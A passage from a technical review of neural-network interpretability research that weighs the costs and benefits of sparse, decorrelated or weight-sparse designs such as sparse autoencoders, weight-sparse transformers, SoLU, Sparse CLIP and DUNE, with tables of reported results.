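### Scores in place of readers

None of these scores requires a person to read anything. Sparse probing gives a high score to an entry that separates the texts in one dataset, regardless of what else activates it. Bricken and colleagues' polysemantic unit, which responds to Korean among other things, could score perfectly on a test containing only Korean and French text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an influential early demonstration of the method, also measured interpretability automatically.

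Word embeddings provide a closer check, because researchers have tested their axes with both people and automated scores. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared four whitened versions of the same 300-dimensional embeddings that differ only by a rotation. For each axis, they took the five highest-scoring words and an intruder word, then divided the intruder's average distance from the five by the average distance among the five. A ratio of 1 means the intruder is, on average, as close to the five words as they are to each other.

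| Axes | Distance ratio | Match to human similarity ratings, 10 numbers per word | Match, all 300 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZCA | 1.04 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| PCA | 1.13 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Varimax | 1.26 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| ICA | 1.57 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared four whitened versions of the same word embeddings, which differ only by rotation. One version used ICA, and another used varimax, an older method that looks for a rotation in which each word has large values on few axes. They measured how well each version matched people's ratings of word similarity, using a rank correlation averaged over six sets of word pairs. With all 300 numbers, the four versions matched people equally well because rotation doesn't change the similarity between words. With only the ten largest numbers kept for each word, the ICA version retained most of the agreement and the others lost more.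 Whitening didn't improve the match when all the numbers were used, as the original embeddings scored 0.48, at least as high as the whitened versions.

The distance ratio is computed from the embeddings, so it doesn't measure whether a person would see what five nearby words have in common. Musil and Mareček gave this kind of test to three human annotators, whose answers favoured ICA, as the automated scores do. All three picked the right intruder for 190 of the 1,024 ICA axis ends, compared with 90 for the raw embeddings. All three chose the same wrong word for 82 ICA ends and 120 raw ones.

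But automated raters may exaggerate the difference. On average, the human annotators found 108 more intruders with ICA than with the raw axes. The gap was 176 for GPT-3.5 and 251 for GPT-4, although the models' tests sampled the words somewhat differently. Automated scores can also disagree about small differences. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with PCA than with the raw axes, while PCA scored slightly better on the distance ratio than ZCA, which stays close to the raw axes, though the two comparisons used different embeddings. A large automated gain, like the one from ICA, therefore probably means that people find the axes easier to interpret, but it is harder to tell whether a gain of 5 percentage points in sparse probing does.

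### Pushing dictionary directions apart

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) trained a Top-K autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on the squared overlap between the directions in its dictionary. This differs from decorrelating activations, because two entries can have perpendicular directions and still always fire together. The dictionary's 65,536 directions can't all be perpendicular in 2,304 dimensions, but their typical overlap can in principle be as low as about 0.02.

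Correlated features benefit from overlapping, so a penalty on overlap should hurt performance. Miller and colleagues avoided this by freezing the dictionary and then fine-tuning the language model to work with it. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems didn't fall, even with the strongest penalty.

The researchers tested whether they could change one concept without disturbing others by switching off the entry for one man's name and switching on the entry for another. They tried every ordered pair of 12 names on 30 problems, 3,960 cases in all. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty. When they replaced the entry for "Mike" with one about aquariums, the model wrote about Aquaman and still solved the problem. With the two weaker penalties, however, the edits disturbed the rest of the answer slightly more than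 they did with no penalty.

Reducing the overlap made the entries easier to control separately, but standard interpretability scores stayed constant across all penalty strengths.

*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) comes closer to testing decorrelation on the entries' activity. It penalises correlations between entries, has no explicit sparsity penalty, and reports features comparable to those of standard sparse autoencoders. But its loss also includes

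$$-\log\sum_j e^{-d_j},$$

where a small $d_j$ means that entry $j$ explains the input well. This term is small as long as at least one entry does so. Unlike whiteness, it can change when the entries are rotated, so the correlation penalty is again not the only thing choosing the axes.

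## What legibility costs and what it gains

The last premise of the argument for decorrelation and sparsity is that the benefits of the pressure outweigh its drawbacks. Reported results range from a thousandfold increase in computing to a small gain in accuracy. Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments hold different things constant.

### Equal compute, equal size or equal data

The interpretability tax is a difference between two losses. Let $L_{\text{legible}}(r)$ be the lowest loss that a legible network reaches with an amount $r$ of some resource, and $L_{\text{ordinary}}(r)$ the lowest loss that an ordinary network reaches with the same amount. The tax is

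$$T(r)=L_{\text{legible}}(r)-L_{\text{ordinary}}(r),$$

and a negative tax is a bonus. The resource can be compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training), size (the number of weights) or data (the number of training examples). Two networks with equal compute can differ enormously in size, so one design can show a bonus by one measure and a tax by another.

The language model in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) is an example. Language models contain *feedforward layers*, which process each word separately. An ordinary one runs every unit on every word. Schug's layer has a far larger pool of units but runs only eight of them for each word, or eight from each of several pools. To choose among a million units, it computes two lists of 1,000 scores and matches each unit to a pair of scores, one from each list, so it needs 2,000 scores instead of a million. The largest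 models use less than 0.1% of their feedforward weights for each word.

Models with the new layer predicted text better than models with ordinary layers when both used the same amount of compute, from $10^{17}$ to $6\times10^{18}$ operations. At equal size and equal data, they would probably predict worse, because an ordinary layer with as many weights would use over a thousand times more of them on each word. That would also give the ordinary model far more compute. Which comparison matters depends on whether memory or the training budget is the tighter limit.

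The evidence that Schug's layer is legible is still slight. Once the layer has selected its units, it is a linear map, which makes it easier to analyse. In a small model trained on children's stories, the layer selected similar units for different characters' names, and units close to those for pronouns. Schug did not test whether people could predict which units would run.

It also matters whether whitening harms the network itself or only a description of it. Whitening alone made the network in *SaliencyDecor* much less accurate, while whitening before training a sparse autoencoder worsened only the reconstructions and left the language model unchanged.

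### Weight-sparse transformers

The largest measured penalty for legibility comes from weight sparsity. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes small language models, trained at OpenAI on Python code, in which most weights are zero. Weight sparsity ties a network to particular axes, because rotating a layer's activity would fill the weight matrices on either side with nonzero entries.

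After each training step, the algorithm keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training begins with all the weights, and the number kept shrinks over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models also have mild activation sparsity, with one activation in four nonzero. Making activations sparser than this worsened the trade-off between performance and legibility.

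To measure legibility, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, the part of the network that can do the task by itself. They froze every unit outside the circuit at its average activity and required the task loss to stay at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. They measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights connecting its units. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicts code equally well.

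The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One unit responds to any opening quote, single or double. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An *attention head*, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first unit to find the opening quote and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and the complete model did make this mistake. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of legibility than a circuit's small size. However, they chose the three circuits they studied for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher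 about a day.

Gao and colleagues plotted circuit size against the loss on ordinary code. Setting more weights to zero in a network of fixed size shrinks the circuits but raises the loss. If the network is made wider while the number of nonzero weights stays the same, the circuits shrink and the loss falls. A wider network has more possible connections, but each unit uses fewer of them. The models in this comparison had between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits legible beyond tens of millions.

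Widening the network does not increase the number of nonzero weights, but it takes much more compute. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run, mainly because of how the hardware works. An H100, a chip widely used for AI, does about 989 trillion operations a second in its matrix units but only about 60 trillion elsewhere, and the matrix units need regular blocks of numbers. Scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks, so the chip either multiplies many zeros or uses its slower circuits. Better software could recover some of the lost efficiency, but Gao and colleagues argue that weight-sparse networks can never be as efficient as dense ones.

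They therefore suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with translators that convert activity between it and an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. A second, similar test had a weaker effect. If the method works on larger models, a company could study its dense model without giving up any performance, although training the sparse model would still be expensive.

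### Softmax linear units and hidden features

A low measured tax can also mean that the illegible part of a network has moved somewhere else. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried to make units more legible by changing the function that each layer applies to its activity. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with

$$\operatorname{SoLU}(x)_i=x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}} ,$$

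which multiplies each unit's activity by its share of an exponential total. Take two activity patterns of the same length, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2). The function turns the one with a single active unit into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), and the one spread over four units into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature therefore keeps most of its strength only if it has a unit to itself. A decorrelation penalty has no such preference.

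On its own, the new function made units much easier to read, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored performance by adding a *LayerNorm* after the function, which subtracts the average activity and rescales the result to a fixed spread. In blinded tests, people could quickly find an explanation for 60% of the units, compared with 35% in ordinary models, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

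The LayerNorm also undoes part of the pressure. Because it rescales everything to the same spread, it gives the same output for (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) as for (2, 0, 2, 0). The new function makes a feature spread over many units very faint, but the LayerNorm can restore it to full strength before it reaches the next layer. People inspected the units before this step, where such a feature is easy to miss. Elhage and colleagues found evidence that some features had become more legible and others harder to find. They still considered the change an improvement, but warned that it could make people think they understood all of a model's features.

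The 60% figure counts units, so it doesn't measure what share of the model's features people had understood. That share could have been much lower. The writer Gwern asked in response whether every method of this kind carries an "interpretability tax", in which a network looks simple on the surface but does its real computation where researchers can't see it. The term can also mean a rise in loss, but comparing losses would not detect the problem Gwern describes.

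### Making room for more units

*Interpretability isn't Free*, a forum post about these results, argues that a network of fixed size and architecture must lose some performance to become more interpretable. If a network does better by storing more concepts than it has units, giving each unit a single meaning must either hurt performance or require more units. Adding units wouldn't remove superposition, because there is always another slightly useful concept to store.

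The argument assumes that ordinary training already makes the best use of every unit. Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks are a counterexample, since they reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic units. A reply to the post suggests that clearly separated parts might even help training find better solutions. Still, the argument leads to a useful prediction that most cases where legibility appears not to hurt performance will be ones where the network was given more capacity.

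Sparse CLIP fits this prediction. The version of CLIP used here represents each photograph or caption by 768 numbers. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, widened this representation 72-fold, to 55,296 units, and added a ReLU so that no unit could be negative. As in non-negative contrastive learning, this is enough to make most units zero. They trained two sparse versions on 2.2 billion pairs of images and text:

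| Test (accuracy, %) | Dense | 0.66% of units active | 0.47% of units active |
|---|---|---|---|
| General classification, average of six tests | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| ImageNet, one of those six | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Fine-grained classification, average of six tests | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Naming an object in a marked box | 53.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
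| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

Sparsity lowers accuracy only slightly in classification but by several points in matching images with captions. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models mostly represent the main object in a photograph, while captions often mention several. Both sparse models have well over 95% zeros, the level at which Kuang and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply, but their layers are so wide that several hundred units remain active.

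The baseline is slightly smaller, because widening the representation adds 14% to the weights of the part that processes images. Qin and colleagues leave open whether the extra weights explain the gains, but their smaller experiments, with 15 million pairs, suggest that width alone does not. Widening a dense CLIP didn't improve it, and adding the ReLU without widening made it worse. So the ReLU reduced performance at equal width, but the loss disappeared with enough extra width.

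The evidence on legibility comes from an automated score, the average similarity of the photographs that activate a unit. The sparser model scored 0.56 on ImageNet, compared with 0.52 for two publicly available sparse autoencoders and 0.49 for the dataset as a whole. The autoencoders came from other CLIP models, so the comparison with them is only rough. Most units respond to text as well as images, so people can name a unit by finding the words that activate it most. One unit responds to photographs of David Beckham and to his name.

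A network can also gain units without changing what it computes. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) split each unit into subunits that add up exactly to the original. For each original unit, they collect the inputs that activate it most and record how much each unit in the previous layer contributed. They then group inputs with similar contributions, assuming that each group represents one concept. They assign each incoming connection to the group in which it clearly matters most. If no group clearly stands out, the groups share the connection.

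Suppose a unit like 4e:55 adds the activity of a whisker detector, a wheel detector and 0.4 times a brightness detector. The cat subunit gets the whisker connection, the car subunit gets the wheel connection, and each gets half of the brightness connection. If these detectors have activities of 3, 0 and 1, the subunits have activities of 3.2 and 0.2, which add up to the original 3.4.

Bağcı and colleagues applied DUNE to DINOv2, with eight times as many subunits as original units, and compared the result with several sparse autoencoders of the same size. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3% with DUNE, but fell to between 77.6% and 82.9% when reconstructions from most of the autoencoders replaced the original activity. One autoencoder preserved the accuracy, but its entries were less coherent than the original units. The similarity score for the inputs that activate a unit most strongly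 was 36 for the original units, 57 for the best autoencoder and 65 for the subunits. Language-model judges also ranked the subunits near the top, just behind an older factorisation method. DUNE has some advantage in this comparison because it uses the layer's 3,072 inputs, while the autoencoders use only its 768 outputs.

Accuracy is unchanged by construction, because the later layers still receive the original polysemantic sums, so it isn't evidence that a network can work with monosemantic units. The drawback for the reader is having eight times as many units to look at. Different original units can also produce duplicate subunits, and the subunits aren't sparse and include negative values. *MonoQPM* (2026) goes further by making the separated concepts part of a transparent prediction, and reports that performance improves.

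### Noise, few examples and new domains

Comparisons on clean, familiar data might also miss the main benefit of legible features. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, trained classifiers on three kinds of features from small image networks. One kind came from ordinary contrastive learning, one from a sparse autoencoder applied to it and one from non-negative contrastive learning. They then replaced some of the training labels with random wrong ones. The results on ImageNet-100 were:

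| Share of labels that are wrong | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| 30% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 63.8% |
| 60% | 54.9% | 58.6% | 60.8% |
| 90% | 34.5% | 45.7% | 48.1% |

On CIFAR-100, non-negative features lowered accuracy by 1.8 points with clean labels and raised it by 9.6 points when 90% of labels were wrong. Learning is still possible with that many wrong labels because they are spread over 99 categories, so the correct label remains about 11 times as common as any other.

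The gains were smaller in the other tests. Non-negative features raised accuracy from 28.9% to 33.3% under the strongest noise added to the images, and from 23.5% to 25.2% on sketches of the same objects. When Zhang and colleagues retrained whole networks with a non-negativity constraint, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 52.9% with a tenth of the training images, but only from 75.6% to 76.1% with all of them.

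They also reproduced the pattern in a toy model that has to store 40 features in 20 dimensions. On clean data, a code with superposition reached 58% accuracy, compared with 50% for a code that kept only 20 features and gave each its own dimension. With noisy labels, the code with superposition reached 26% and the other reached 31%. The tax argument therefore holds for this model on clean data but not with noisy labels.

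But it isn't clear that monosemanticity causes the gains in the real networks, because sparse features also give a classifier fewer ways to memorise wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues compare them with a standard classifier on dense features, not one with stronger protection against memorising. Cogswell and colleagues' decorrelation penalty would have been an interesting control, since they designed it to reduce overfitting.

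The measure of monosemanticity, the same category share used in the paper that introduced non-negative contrastive learning, is also unfair to the ordinary features. In a dense code, every photograph activates every unit, so with 100 equally common categories each unit scores 1% whatever it represents. The ordinary features score exactly 1%, and the non-negative ones score 12.3%. The gap shows that the non-negative features are more selective, but not that they are more legible, since a legible dense unit would also score 1%.

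The experiments on language models measure legibility even less directly, by the share of activations that are zero. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Such fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's safety training. The model's score for unsafe answers rose from 4.8 to 7.9 with the usual method but fell to 3.5 with a sparse version, which was also 2 points more accurate. On a second dataset, made up of instructions, the two methods scored almost the same, at 6.1 and 6.0.

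### Sparse weights without simpler decisions

Making weights sparse takes much less compute after training than during it. *Pruning* removes weights from a finished network, which is then usually retrained a little to recover accuracy. If pruned networks had small circuits like those in Gao and colleagues' models, a technique that engineers already use to save memory would also make networks legible, with almost no extra compute.

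*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Siyu Zhang, 2026) tests this on vision transformers trained to recognise ImageNet objects, with 70% or 90% of their weights removed. The test would have needed a fair way to compare circuits across models for each of 100 categories, and the usual search has two known flaws.

In 2026, Jacob Drori argued that weight-sparse circuits may not be faithful to the models they come from, and raised two problems with the pruning used to find them. Pruning can find a circuit that follows the correct labels instead of the model's own decisions, and removing units lets later LayerNorms amplify the ones that remain. Siyu Zhang therefore searched for circuits that reproduce each model's own decisions, limited the amplification, and compared circuits that were equally accurate.

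The pruned networks did not have smaller circuits:

| Network | Accuracy | Nodes in an average circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 15.0% |
| 90% of weights removed, retrained on labels | 61.5% | 15.8% |
| 90% of weights removed, retrained to imitate the original | 62.6% | 15.9% |

With 70% of the weights removed, the circuits contained 15.6% or 15.8% of the nodes, depending on the retraining, compared with 15% in the original network. Even 15% is about 11,000 nodes, far too many for a person to follow. The circuits did contain three to nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. They do seem to capture something real. In a network that Siyu Zhang pruned without retraining, restoring the missing weights inside each category's circuit undid 93% of the damage, while restoring as many weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

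Gao and colleagues measured circuits by their edges, so part of their 16-fold difference could have the same cause. But their circuit for closing strings also has very few nodes. A likely explanation for the different results is that training with sparse weights lets a network organise its computation around them, while pruning removes weights from a computation that already exists. Nobody has tested this by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

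The experiment also shows why a baseline needs the same retraining as the pruned network. One score measures how well a network's most important units separate a category from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Retraining alone lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.77, while pruning 70% of the weights and retraining lowered it to 0.79. Comparing the pruned network only with the original would make pruning look harmful.

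### Reading features and using them

Legible features could still be worth some sacrifice if they let people control a model. *Steering* means changing a model's output by turning particular features up or down. Bağcı and colleagues steered a model that describes photographs by suppressing the subunits for a concept such as cake. At several levels of concept removal, suppressing subunits preserved more of the rest of the description than suppressing the original units or sparse autoencoder features did.

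More legible features aren't reliably better for steering. In a study of 90 sparse autoencoders (ICLR 2026), interpretability was only weakly linked to usefulness for steering. Miller and colleagues also found that pushing dictionary directions apart made names easier to swap without improving interpretability scores. A person can understand what activates a feature without knowing what amplifying it will do, because the effect depends on later layers.
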